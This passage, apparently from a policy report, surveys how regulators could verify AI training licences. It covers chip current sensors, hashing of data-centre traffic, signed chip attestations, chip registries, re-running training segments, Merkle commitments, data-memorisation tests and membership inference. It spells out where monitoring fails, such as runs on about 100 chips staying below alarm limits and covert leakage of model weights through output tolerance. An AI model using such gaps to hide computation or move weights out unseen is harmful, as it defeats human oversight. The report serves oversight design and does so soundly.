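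| Built-in counters | Laboratory, up to 8 chips | 98.2% accuracy over all work tested | 43–87% caught in the hardest cases | 3.06% of other work |
| Current, compared with examples of training | Laboratory, one chip | 97% accuracy | 48–88% caught in the hardest case, at least 98% with an extra rule | No single rate |
| Current, compared with declared work | Laboratory, one chip | All flagged | All 188 episodes caught | One in 8.8 hours, mostly idle |

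### From one sensor to 100,000

One false alarm every 8.8 hours is tolerable for one chip. If 100,000 sensors each made errors independently at that rate, they would raise about 11,000 false alarms an hour, or three a second. An inspectorate could not investigate each one, so it would have to combine alarms from many sensors.

Combining the sensors' alarms works well if their errors are independent. If each false alarm lasts 30 seconds, a sensor is in false alarm about 0.095 per cent of the time, so about 95 of the 100,000 sensors are in false alarm at any moment. That number would almost never reach 200 by chance. A rule that calls inspectors when 200 sensors are in alarm would therefore produce very few false calls, and a hidden run on 1,000 chips would trigger it at once.

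A run on 100 chips could stay below the limit. 100 H100s would need about 79 years to perform 10^26 operations at 40 per cent utilisation, so this gap hardly matters for pretraining. But the same chips could complete the preference-training stage of Tülu 405B in about three and a half hours. A system tuned to find large runs would miss post-training of that size.

The weak point is the assumption that errors on different chips are independent, because a software update or a change in the model being served alters the current in thousands of chips at once. In one of Kimpson's trials, comparison with a reference recorded on a single day wrongly flagged 29 per cent of the same declared work on other days. If that happened across a whole cluster, it would look like a very large hidden run.

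A regulator could reduce the problem by checking how long alarms last as well as how many there are, since a large run would set off the same sensors for weeks. It could also put sensors on randomly chosen chips. If a hidden run used 1 per cent of the cluster, 300 sensors would have about a 95 per cent chance of covering at least one of its chips. A site meter could then show whether the alarms coincided with a new beat. Nobody has yet tested this combination on a real cluster.

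### Fingerprints of network traffic

A trained model is of little use to anyone outside the data centre unless its weights or answers can leave. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (June 2026), Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues proposed recording everything that enters or leaves the data centre. A device on each cable would compute a hash of the traffic, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. The regulator would receive only the hashes, and the developer would keep the data.

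Later the regulator could pick some hashes and ask for the data behind them. A secure facility would check that the data match the hashes and that the declared work produces those outputs. If the developer had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one misreported record. The regulator never has to read the rest of the traffic. Passive splitters in the optical fibre let each side check the other's equipment.

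The scheme makes it hard to get the results of hidden computation off the site, but does not prevent the computation. This makes it less useful for a model kept for internal use, because a short answer from the model can be very valuable and takes very little bandwidth to send. Inspectors would also have to make sure that the site had no other outside connection.

Some information could leak even on the recorded cables. A language model's output is difficult to reproduce exactly, so a checker has to tolerate small differences, which could carry about 0.1 bits per token. For a cluster of 200,000 chips at full output, Cankaya and colleagues estimate a worst case of 40 million bits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Software that makes outputs exactly repeatable would reduce the leak, and some developers already use it. The device exists only as a design,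 and Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

### Chips that sign reports of their own activity

External sensors would matter less if the chips produced reports that their owner could not alter. Part of the technology for this exists. Nvidia builds a secret key into each data-centre chip during manufacture, and the chip uses a key derived from it to sign an attestation, a report on the software it is running. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of these chips, the report contains measurements and data that identify the chip's firmware and driver. Nvidia's certificates let an outsider confirm that the signature came from a genuine chip.

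The host computer can provide a signed measurement of the software it loaded at launch, which an inspector could use to confirm that the machine had started an approved program. But the same training program can produce very different models depending on the data and settings it receives afterwards, so this evidence does not identify the run.

Attestation coverage of large clusters has improved. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) noted that the H100's protected mode, which supports attestation, left the direct links between chips unencrypted. In April 2026, Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still listed the lack of multi-chip support as the main limitation. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, published in August 2026, describes a newer generation of chips that encrypts those links and supports attestation of the whole multi-chip system.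 This removes one obstacle within each system, but a frontier run connects thousands of them.

For a licence, the most useful report would be a signed count of the operations a chip had performed. In the design O'Gara and colleagues describe, a protected meter on the chip counts the activity, the chip signs the total with its private key, and the regulator checks the signature with the matching public key. Existing chips count operations, but engineers designed those counters for finding faults, and software can access them. Rahman and Tajdari say their classifier would need the same protection before it could be used on a developer's own machines: counters that the owner cannot alter, signed readings that nobody can replay later, and proof that the monitoring software is genuine.

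Secure meters need new hardware. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years before enough chips have them, which means roughly 2032 to 2034 if work began now. Other proposals would have chips save snapshots of the weights so that parts of the training can be re-run. Ansari argues that the hardware need not be impossible to break, as long as tampering leaves a visible trace. That standard is reasonable for a licensed company, because evidence of tampering could itself count as a breach of the licence.

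Even reliable reports cover only the chips that send them, so the regulator also needs a list of the chips from someone other than the developer.

### Chips the regulator does not know about

The number of AI chips unaccounted for puts a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reports that 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced can be traced to the company that owns them. Much of the remainder can probably be traced too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. There is no evidence that anyone has gathered those chips in one place.

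The limit is too loose to rule out a run above the threshold. If 10,000 of the missing chips, or 1 per cent, were H100s in one cluster, they could perform 10^26 operations in about 290 days at 40 per cent utilisation. *How to Catch a GPU* describes a site with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s as difficult to conceal, but does not rule out a secret one.

Large sites are conspicuous because they use so much electricity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, so 10,000 would need about 13 megawatts. Around 500 data centres worldwide have more than 10 megawatts of capacity, so Salvador's assumption that few sites could host such a run looks doubtful. If chips keep becoming 1.6 times as energy-efficient each year, the work of those 100,000 H100s will need only about 32 megawatts in three years.

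Regulators can look for heat in infrared satellite images, search news reports and social media for unexplained construction, and inspect suspicious sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also suggests checking the records of companies that supply data centres, which need many specialised components besides chips. Smaller sites are harder to find with these methods, and training spread across distant sites is becoming more practical. According to Ansari, companies have already pretrained models of up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections.

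Random inspections are more likely to find a hidden site when there are more of them. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) examines hidden networks in the United States made of sites with 16 to 2,048 chips each. The smaller the sites, the more of them the operator needs. Suppose 5,000 places could host a hidden site. If 50 of them do, inspectors need to visit about 290 at random to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only 5 do, they need to visit about 2,250.

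The chance of detection needed to deter an operator from cheating depends on how the penalty compares with the gain. The same study uses the rule that a rational operator cheats only if the chance of being caught times the penalty is less than the chance of escaping times the gain. A 25 per cent chance of detection is therefore enough if the penalty is three times the gain, but 50 per cent is needed if the two are equal.

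A chip registry would reduce the need for searching. Each advanced chip would have an identity number, and its owners would report every sale, move and disposal. This is practical because fewer than two dozen plants made chips of the relevant generations in 2023. Customs data can already help show where chips went missing between countries.

Chips could also confirm their location by answering a coded message from a server at a known place. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a quick answer proves that the chip is within a certain distance of the server. Ansari cites an estimate that such a system would need several dozen servers and cost less than a million dollars over several years.

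These records would give a licensing inspector an independent total to compare with the developer's own accounts. If suppliers delivered 120,000 chips and the developer's declared sites hold 110,000, the developer has to explain where the other 10,000 went. It may have resold them, scrapped them or kept them in a warehouse, and an inspector can check each of those explanations by visiting a site or examining another company's books. A registry started now would track new chips from the factory, but its operators would have to trace the ownership of the 20 million already made.

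## Checking the training record by re-running parts of it

A chip registry and a list of declared jobs give the regulator an idea of how much computing a developer had and what it was for. To find out whether a declared run happened as described, the regulator can repeat short stretches of it and compare the results with the developer's. This is possible only if the developer has kept a training record of the run's checkpoints, data order, settings and code.

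The method works because a training step repeated from the same weights, with the same data and settings, always gives nearly the same new weights. If the developer used data other than what the record shows, or skipped part of the run, re-running some stretches from their starting weights will not reproduce the weights recorded at their end. Repeating the whole run would expose all of these stretches but take as much computation as the original, so the inspector re-runs a random selection.

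### From ownership disputes to regulation

Jia and colleagues introduced this kind of check in 2021 as Proof-of-Learning. They wanted to settle disputes over who had trained a model, since a thief who copies the finished weights does not have the earlier checkpoints. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes the procedure. The trainer saves a checkpoint every k steps, along with the data used in between. The verifier confirms that the first weights look random, picks several pairs of neighbouring checkpoints and repeats the k steps between them. It accepts the record if the resulting weights are within a small distance of the recorded ones. Jia and colleagues tried this on image classifiers far smaller than today's language models.

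Other researchers later made false records that passed the original check and took less computation to produce than honest training. Newer designs therefore require the trainer to commit to the record before learning which parts the verifier will re-run.

Shavit adapted the idea for regulators, who face a harder problem. Unlike a thief, a developer that breaks its licence has the true training record, and it may be willing to spend more than the run cost to forge a convincing false one. Shavit knew of no method that was provably secure against such a developer.

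The framework includes several rules that would make cheating harder. The developer commits to its settings and data at the start, before it can know what weights the run will produce. It also has to generate the initial weights from a short number using a known formula, so that it cannot report one long run as several short ones, which matters for a licence with a compute threshold. The regulator keeps some of its tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does.

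In reinforcement learning, the model generates much of its training data during the run, so the developer cannot commit to that data in advance, only as the model generates it.

### Committing to the record

To commit to a file, the developer keeps the file and sends the regulator its hash, the same kind of fingerprint proposed for network traffic. SHA-256, a common hash function, gives a 32-byte fingerprint for a file of any size. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same fingerprint, so the regulator can detect a later swap.

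A Merkle tree combines the fingerprints of many files into one. For a run with four segments, A, B, C and D, the developer hashes each segment to get its fingerprint, then hashes the fingerprints of A and B together and those of C and D together, and then hashes those two results to get the root. The regulator needs to store only the root. To prove later that segment C was in the record, the developer hands over C, the fingerprint of D and the joint fingerprint of A and B, and the regulator recomputes the root and checks that it matches the stored one. With 10,000 segments, the proof takes 14 fingerprints, or 448 bytes.

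Hashing terabytes of weights one piece after another would slow training. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a design for auditing fine-tuning that avoids this by splitting the data into chunks, hashing them in parallel on the AI chips, and then hashing the list of results.

Once the regulator has the root, it draws the segments to check. The draw should depend on a number that did not exist when the developer committed. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) suggests using the hash of the next block in a public ledger, which would also let both sides confirm that nobody rigged the draw.

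For each segment drawn, the developer supplies the starting weights, the data batches, the recorded end weights and the state of the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights and keeps running averages of its past adjustments. A machine that both sides trust checks these files against the root and repeats the steps. In *SciCheck*, it then calculates the error:

e = ‖ŵ − w′‖ / ‖ŵ − w‖

Here w stands for the starting weights, w′ for the recorded end weights and ŵ for the end weights from the repeat. The double bars mean the distance between two sets of weights, which is the square root of the sum of their squared differences. An error of 0.01 means the recorded end weights differ from the repeated ones by 1 per cent of the distance the weights moved during the segment. The inspector accepts the segment if the error is below a set tolerance.

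The check shows that the recorded data led to the recorded weights, but not whether the developer was allowed to use that data or described it correctly.

### How many segments to repeat

If a share s of the segments is false and the inspector repeats k of them chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one false segment is at least 1 − (1 − s)^k, provided that every false segment fails when repeated. If 1 per cent of segments are false, 300 checks give a chance of 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 per cent. If one segment in 10,000 is false, 300 checks give only a 3 per cent chance, and reaching 95 per cent would take about 30,000 independent draws.

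The work involved in 300 checks depends on the length of the segments. The example run from the earlier sections used 50,000 chips for 56 days to train a model with 400 billion active parameters. If the model is dense and a checkpoint takes 12 bytes per parameter (4 for the weight and 8 for the optimiser's running averages), each checkpoint is 4.8 terabytes.

| Segments in the run | Length of each | Share of the run repeated in 300 checks | Storage for all checkpoints |
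|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 80 minutes | 30% | 4.8 petabytes |
| 10,000 | 8 minutes | 3% | 48 petabytes |
| 100,000 | 48 seconds | 0.3% | 480 petabytes |

Shorter segments take less computation to check but require more storage. Nguyen and colleagues reduce the storage by having the trainer commit at the end of each epoch (a pass through the data), after which the verifier draws its segments and the trainer deletes the rest. This took 5 to 17 times less space than keeping every checkpoint. In the 10,000-segment example, with daily draws, the trainer would hold less than a petabyte of data awaiting a draw at any time, plus about 3 petabytes for the segments already drawn.

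Choosing segments to check during the run creates a new problem if the total number of checks is fixed, because the developer will know when the last one has happened. Nguyen and colleagues propose giving every segment the same independent chance of selection, so that the developer can't use past selections to predict later ones.

A single false segment can still matter, because each of the 10,000 segments contains about 9.6 × 10^21 operations. That is about 19 times as many as in the preference-training stage that improved Tülu 405B, a model of similar size. A 3 per cent chance of detection would also be a weak deterrent, because the penalty would have to be more than 32 times the gain to deter a rational operator who weighs one against the other.

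An inspector can improve on these odds by treating segments differently, such as by repeating in full the post-training stages that use little compute. The inspector should also check that the fingerprint at the end of each segment matches the one at the start of the next, and that the last fingerprint matches the finished model. This only requires comparing hashes, and without it a developer could commit to one run and submit the model from another. *SciCheck* does not yet include this check.

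### What SciCheck found

Nguyen and colleagues tested their framework in November 2026 on three kinds of small neural network, with between 100,000 and 500,000 parameters. One classified particle-physics events, one told cats from dogs, and one reconstructed handwritten digits. The example frontier model has 800,000 times as many parameters as the largest of these.

In each test, the verifier repeated ten segments of 50 steps. It rejected every run in which the trainer had corrupted the training calculations or some of the data, because the corruption affected every segment. It missed some runs that were partly fabricated. The last column below shows the formula's upper limit on how many such runs should pass.

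| Share of the run never computed | Passed the check | Predicted limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31–49% | 35% |
| 30% | 2–4% | 3% |
| 50% | 0% | 0.1% |

The largest excess over the limit came almost entirely from unlucky draws, so the sampling arithmetic describes the experiment fairly well.

The verifier also looked for signs of cheating in statistics that the trainer reported at every step, such as the loss and the size of the adjustments to the weights. These statistics were almost useless for detecting made-up runs. When the researchers paired a random made-up run with a random honest one, the best detector rated the made-up run as more suspicious at most 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. An inspector who only reads a developer's loss curves has the same problem, because a plausible curve does not prove that anyone did the computation.

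The full procedure took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computing as training the model again, mostly because the verifier trained a reference model. No regulator could do that for a frontier run. Repeating the ten segments took less than 1.5 seconds, compared with 6 to 25 seconds to retrain a mid-sized model. Only this part of the procedure could be practical at scale. The experiments did not include the commitments to a ledger or false records built to pass a re-run, so whether the newer rules have fixed the weakness in Proof-of-Learning remains untested.

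### Rounding differences

Computers round the result of each calculation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.004 to 1.00 and then adds another 0.004, the total stays at 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and adding that to 1.00 gives 1.01. In a training run, thousands of chips add up their results, and the order can change from one repeat to the next. The differences are tiny at first but grow with every step.

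The inspector therefore needs a tolerance wide enough to allow for differences between honest runs, but this can also let small changes through. Nguyen and colleagues set the tolerance at ten times the largest error among honest segments of the verifier's own run. For the network that classified cats and dogs, the tolerance varied between 0.05 and 0.84 from one verifier to another. At 0.84, a recorded result could be wrong by most of the distance the weights had moved and still pass. Even so, the check wrongly rejected about 3 per cent of honest runs of that network.

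A developer can remove the differences by fixing the order of every calculation. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a language model, with about a billion parameters judging by its name, that was trained so that every step gives exactly the same bits on Nvidia chips, Apple chips and ordinary processors. The developers published the data, a hash for every step and a checkpoint every 100 steps, and anyone can repeat any part of the pretraining run on a home computer. The check needs no tolerance for small differences, because a single differing bit means something has changed.

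The matrix multiplications that make up most of the work ran several times slower than with standard software, partly because the run had to be exactly repeatable and partly because the model used an unusual 8-bit number format. Few frontier developers would accept such a slowdown for a whole run unless a licence required it. Still, *OPEN-1B* shows that exact repetition is possible with a model about 2,000 times the size of the largest in *SciCheck*.

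### Who owns the trusted machine

Repeating a segment requires the weights and the data, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Shavit proposes doing this in a "trusted cluster" that both sides have inspected and that has no connection to the outside world. The developer brings in the files, and the cluster checks that they match the earlier hashes, repeats the segments and releases only the verdict. The same cluster could check other licence terms, for example by testing the finished model.

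*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls shared computing of this kind "a tall order" for rival governments. A domestic regulator has an easier task because it can make cooperation a condition of the licence. Deciding who should own the cluster would still be difficult. A government cluster would hold the secrets of every licensed company and attract thieves, while a developer could rig a cluster it maintained to produce whatever result it wanted.

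The cluster would also be expensive. Repeating 3 per cent of the example run would take 1,500 chips of the same type 56 days. A cluster of that size would divide the work differently from the original 50,000 chips, changing the order of additions and increasing the rounding differences. The software behind *OPEN-1B* deals with this by replaying the exchanges between chips one at a time, on a single device if necessary.

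Shavit suggests a cheaper first stage in which the developer does some of the work. The inspector picks a segment and asks for extra checkpoints from it, each with a lower loss than the last. A developer with a true record can recompute them on its own machines, which leaves the trusted cluster less to repeat. Shavit thought developers would accept an added cost of 1 per cent much more readily than one of 20 per cent.

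### Connecting the record to the chips

Re-running can confirm the declared jobs, but finding a run that has no record requires outside evidence, such as the chip totals in the previous section.

Shavit's framework would get that evidence from the chips. At random moments, software built into each chip would pause it, copy the part of the model's weights in its memory to the developer's storage, and save a hash of the copy where the developer could not change it. Inspectors would later pick chips at random from a registry, check them for tampering and read the hashes. For each hash, the developer would have to produce a training record that leads to those weights, which it could not do for a run without a record.

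The number of chips inspectors must examine depends heavily on the size of run they want to catch. Shavit assumed one snapshot per chip every ten days and a 90 per cent chance of catching a run within a month of its end. For a developer with 100,000 H100s and a threshold of 1.27 × 10^26 operations, inspectors would have to examine about 60 chips a year. If the threshold were 3.14 × 10^23 operations, the amount used to train GPT-3 in 2020, they would have to examine 24,300. The 90 per cent chance applies only to runs of at least twice the threshold, because snapshots from early in a run show a model that is still below it. A regulator that wants to catch smaller runs can do the calculation with a lower threshold.

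The framework is a design that nobody has tested on a cluster. The chip's software would have to find the weights in memory, whose layout varies between training programs. Chips doing other work, such as climate modelling, would need an exemption until someone finds a reliable way to tell that work from training. Developers would also have to keep records for small experiments, because inspectors cannot tell from a fragment of weights how large a run it came from. For a company that runs many experiments a day, these records may be a heavier burden than the record of the main run.

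### Mathematical proof instead of repetition

A zero-knowledge proof would make the trusted machine unnecessary. It is a mathematical certificate that a computation gave a certain result, and it reveals nothing else about the data that went in. A developer could prove that the committed data and settings produced the committed weights, and the regulator could check the proof on an ordinary computer without seeing any of them. The proof would cover every step, so the regulator would not need to choose a sample of steps to check.

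Producing such a proof takes far more work than the training itself. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, says that training is much harder to prove than a single use of a model because it runs for so long, it often involves randomness, and each step depends on the one before. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) says that proving the full training of a language model takes too much computation to be practical. Its largest example is VGG-11, an image classifier. A system called Kaizen needs about 15 minutes to prove one step of VGG-11's training, so proving 100,000 steps one after another would take nearly three years.

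Proofs of fine-tuning are closer to practical use when the developer trains only a small set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), each step took about 17 or 31 seconds to prove, depending on how many weights were added. At the faster rate, proving 10,000 steps would take about two days. A laptop could check the final proof in under a fifth of a second. The method does not cover pretraining, or post-training that changes all of a model's weights.

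Liang and colleagues avoid the computation needed to prove a whole training run by proving only a checkpoint's loss. The developer commits to a checkpoint, the auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves the checkpoint's loss on that text. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving the main operations took 131 seconds. The proof prevents a developer from substituting another model or preparing for the test text, but it does not show how the checkpoint was trained. Re-running is still the only one of these methods that could check a frontier model's training history with a plausible amount of computation.

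### Signed records

Another approach is to have a neutral party watch the training and sign a record of it. Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026), in *AIBoMGen*, built a platform that does this. A developer submits its data, starting model and settings. The platform trains the model, hashes everything that goes in and comes out, and signs the list of hashes. Anyone with the platform's public key can later check that the files haven't changed.

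Signing added less than 0.4 seconds to jobs that lasted from 13 seconds to nearly four minutes on a single consumer graphics card. But the platform can certify the training only because users have to choose from a few approved procedures and cannot run their own code. This would not suit a frontier developer that constantly rewrites its training software. A signature also does not verify the quality of the data, and anyone who stole the platform's signing key could produce false records.

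*AIBoMGen* deliberately avoids secure hardware and relies on control of the platform. Other systems use reports signed by the hardware, as in the attestation described earlier. Atlas records training steps inside a protected area of an Intel processor, and AICert ties the settings, data and final weights to measurements that a security chip takes when the machine starts. Vandendriessche and colleagues object that such systems depend on nearly perfect hardware security, although researchers have repeatedly found leaks in Intel's protected areas. They expect future versions of AIBoMGen to add secure hardware, which would let developers run more of their own code.

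Signed records and re-running would work well together under a licence. Signatures can cover every job with little computation, and occasional re-runs would show whether the signed records can be trusted.

### The cryptography behind commitments and signatures

All these methods rely on certain mathematical problems being too hard to solve. A developer that could make two files with the same hash could commit to one and later show the regulator the other. Anyone who could work out a chip's private signing key from its public key could forge the chip's signature on false reports.

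Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026 that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The statement does not name any algorithms. The companies said the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Two days earlier, NIST (2026), which sets those standards, had said it remained confident in them and urged organisations to adopt them faster.

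The best clues to what is affected come from guidance the US National Security Agency issued on 2 December. The agency told organisations to look for several older signature and key-exchange methods, including many that use elliptic curves, a type of mathematics common in digital signatures. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred that the widely used 256-bit curves are broken or much weaker than experts had thought. According to Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the security expert Bruce Schneier heard the same about one of those curves from a source he considers reliable. There was no official confirmation.

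The part of the guidance that Valsorda quotes lists no hash functions, so there is no public evidence against hash commitments or Merkle trees, although the joint statement does not explicitly clear them either. Signatures are more exposed because many use the curves in question. Some zero-knowledge proofs rely on pairings, which the guidance lists, while others need only hash functions.

A regulator can limit the damage by receiving each Merkle root directly and recording the date in its own files, so the commitment does not depend on anyone's signature. It can also require post-quantum signatures on new records and have old records signed again before forging their original signatures becomes practical. Keys built into chips are harder to replace than software, so the regulator would need to find out which signature method each type of chip uses.

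The licensing authority would also need to know which algorithms are weak. Anthropic and OpenAI reported their findings to the US government but have restricted access to them, and both companies would be among the first to need a training licence. Unless the government shared the details, the authority's inspectors would know less about how reliable their evidence was than the companies they were inspecting.

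## Tracing where the training data came from

An inspector who re-runs segments of a training run must still find out what the data was and whether the developer was entitled to use it. A licence could require a developer to make any of four claims about its data, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence for it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The developer used this data set | Tests of checkpoints, re-run segments | The developer used other data as well |
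| The developer used nothing else | A record of every update to the weights, re-run segments, chip totals | Small additions in steps that nobody repeated |
| The data contains no prohibited material | A search of the data | Material that the search misses or the developer never declared |
| The developer obtained the data lawfully | Contracts, purchase records, crawler logs | Permissions that are missing, forged or narrower than the use |

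It is especially hard to show with a list that nothing else was used. In a copyright case against Meta in September 2026, the company had identified only nine magazine issues, spread over 17 years, as training material. The judge said the idea that there were only nine "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. The list looked suspicious because it was so short, but a list of nine thousand issues could have been just as incomplete without looking odd.

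### What a checkpoint remembers

A model predicts a text slightly better just after training on it, and the advantage fades as training moves on to other texts. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, turned this effect into a test of whether a developer used the data it declared, in the order it declared. They measure how well a checkpoint W remembers a text d:

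M(d, W) = average loss on held-out texts − loss on d

If the average loss is 3.0 on texts held back from training and the loss on d is 2.8, M is 0.2. The inspector calculates M for a sample of texts from each segment, at the checkpoints before and after that segment. If the record is accurate, M should jump at the checkpoint that ends the segment.

The developer also has to commit to a data order that it cannot change later. It hashes every item in the data set, combines the hashes into one number, and uses that number to generate both the initial weights and the order of the data. Changing a single bit of the data changes the order completely. If the developer later swapped in a more acceptable data set, the new order would therefore not match what its checkpoints had memorized.

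Choi and colleagues tested the method on a 124-million-parameter GPT-2, which they trained on 8.8 billion tokens of web text with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. On average, memorization of each segment peaked at the checkpoint immediately after the model trained on it. The effect also appeared in Pythia, a family of open models, and was clearer at 1 billion parameters than at 70 million. It weakened near the end of training, when each step changes the weights less. This is a drawback because developers often save their most carefully selected data for the late stages.

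With a 1 per cent sample, the test takes about 1.3 per cent of the original training compute. The inspector needs about four loss calculations for each sampled text, and each takes a third of the compute needed to train on that text, so the total is 4 × 1% × 1/3.

### How small a change escapes notice

The memory test can put an upper limit on how much declared data a developer skipped. The inspector finds the jump in M that 10 per cent of held-out texts fall below. Texts the developer skipped should behave like held-out texts, so about 10 per cent of them should fall below that mark too. If only 2 per cent of all the declared texts do, the developer can have skipped at most about 2/10, or 20 per cent, of the segment. In the GPT-2 experiments, Choi and colleagues removed 5, 50 or 95 per cent of the data, and the estimate consistently distinguished even the 5 per cent removal from honest training.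 Because the estimate is only an upper limit, a high figure is a reason to re-run the segment but does not prove that anything is missing.

Added data is harder to find, because the inspector cannot test a checkpoint's memory of undeclared texts. Choi and colleagues added undeclared data to a single segment, either 50 per cent more of the same kind of web text or 5 per cent of computer code. The memory test showed no difference in either case. But the weights had moved unusually far during the segment, and re-running it exposed the addition.

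The 5 per cent addition was about 25 million tokens, or 0.3 per cent of the whole run. In the example frontier run from earlier sections, with 40 trillion tokens in 10,000 segments, 5 per cent of one segment would be 200 million tokens, enough for more than a thousand books. Nobody has shown that changes in the weights would reveal an addition of that size in so large a model, and an inspector who re-ran 300 random segments would probably miss the one containing it. Choi and colleagues say their protocol cannot yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off), since both can involve very little data. They also warn that a combination of several kinds of cheating might evade tests that catch each kind alone.

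### Recording every update

The main improvement since 2023 is to record the data used in every update to the weights instead of testing checkpoints afterwards. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a program that runs alongside the training and fingerprints the weights before and after each update, together with the batch of data used. The program chains the fingerprints together so that nobody can remove or replace one unnoticed, and it repeats a random 1 per cent of the updates to check that the declared data produced the change.

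An inspector can search the record to find out whether a passage was in any batch. The search matches text, so it would not find a paraphrase or a translation.

Liu and Sharma's system detected additions, removals and substitutions almost every time in the amounts that earlier research had found sufficient to corrupt a model. Choi and colleagues' tests did not reliably detect additions. Very small additions can still escape Liu and Sharma's system. If it catches an addition only when it repeats an update that used the added text, it has a 95 per cent chance of finding undeclared text used in 300 updates, but only about a 10 per cent chance if the text was used in ten.

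In tests on models of up to 2 billion parameters, using two chips, the method made training take up to 19 per cent longer and use up to 11 per cent more memory. The slowdown is close to the 20 per cent that Shavit expected developers to resist, and the overhead on a cluster of thousands of chips is unknown. The fast version also assumes that the developer cannot forge or alter the recording program, even though it runs on the developer's own machines. A regulator would probably want that program to run inside protected hardware.

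### Membership inference

An inspector without a training record can try membership inference, which uses a model's outputs to judge whether a particular text was in its training data. Most methods start from the loss, since a model tends to predict text better if it was trained on it. But a model also predicts common phrases and simple prose better, even if they weren't in its training data.

Many early tests overstated how well methods can identify texts in a model's training data. They compared old texts that were in the data with newer texts that were not, so a method could score well by recognising when a text was written. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by comparing texts a model was trained on shortly before a given checkpoint with texts it was trained on only afterwards. Both sets come from the same source, in random order.

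*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) is one of the most careful tests so far. It used OLMo 2, a family of models whose developers have published all the training data, and matched texts inside and outside that data for vocabulary and, where possible, for date and quality. A simple classifier that used only the words, not the model, did no better than chance, which suggests that the matching worked.

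They then tried 18 methods on models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The usual score is the AUC, the chance that a method ranks a random training text above a random outside text. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. The best methods averaged 0.68. One of these, also among the simplest, compares the model's loss on a text with how much an ordinary file compressor can shrink that text. It scored 0.59 on pretraining data. Its highest average, 0.78, was for a middle stage of training that included curated mathematics problems, by far the easiest material to detect. Results improved with model size up to 13 billion parameters and then levelled off.

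An AUC of 0.68 is too low to support an accusation about a single text. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flags 1 per cent of texts outside the training data will catch only about 5 per cent of training texts. Under the same assumption, and with independent errors, averaging the scores of 50 texts from each source would catch about 99 per cent of the sources used, with the same rate of false alarms.

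That only works if the comparison texts are well matched. When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched the two groups, the AUC of some methods moved by up to 0.42. Averaging cannot remove an error that affects every text in the same direction.

*Pop Quiz Attack* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better result, an average AUC of 0.873 on six older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The method turns texts into multiple-choice questions and uses a model's answers to infer whether it was trained on each text. Most of these models' developers have not published their pretraining data, so nobody can screen the comparison texts against it as Shi and colleagues did. The method may be better, but the two figures do not show by how much.

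Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, object to using any such score as proof. An accuser would have to show that the method rarely gives the same result for a model that never trained on the text. Measuring that rate directly would require training the same model again without the text, which is far too expensive for a frontier model.

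Membership inference, which tests whether a model was trained on a given text, is more useful to a licensing inspector than to an outside accuser when checking declared data. With the checkpoints and the declared data order, the inspector can use texts scheduled for later in the run as a comparison group and measure the false-alarm rate. For an undeclared source, the inspector still has to find comparable texts that the model certainly never saw, so a high membership score is best treated as a reason to investigate.

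### Searching for hazardous material

Suppose a licence prohibits training on detailed instructions for making dangerous pathogens or attacking computer systems. Inspectors could visit the developer, draw documents at random from the declared data and check each one for such material. They would also compare each document's fingerprint with the hash commitment to confirm that it came from the data used in the run.

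If a share f of the documents is hazardous, inspectors need to read about 3/f documents for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one hazardous one. The table applies this to 40 trillion tokens, which is 40 billion documents if they average 1,000 tokens each.

| Hazardous documents in the data | Share | Sample needed |
|---|---|---|
| 40 million | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 400,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
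| 10,000 | 1 in 4 million | 12 million |
| 100 | 1 in 400 million | 1.2 billion |

People could read 3,000 documents, but the larger samples need software. If a classifier detects 80 per cent of hazardous documents, the sample for the third row rises from 12 million to 15 million documents. If it also wrongly flags one harmless document in 1,000, experts must read about 15,000 flagged documents to find about three hazardous ones.

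Inspectors can sample far fewer documents if they look where the hazardous ones are likely to be. If all 10,000 hazardous documents are among 40 million papers and web pages on the life sciences, a random sample of 12,000 from that group is enough. This works only if the developer sorted its data honestly, so inspectors would also need to sample the rest.

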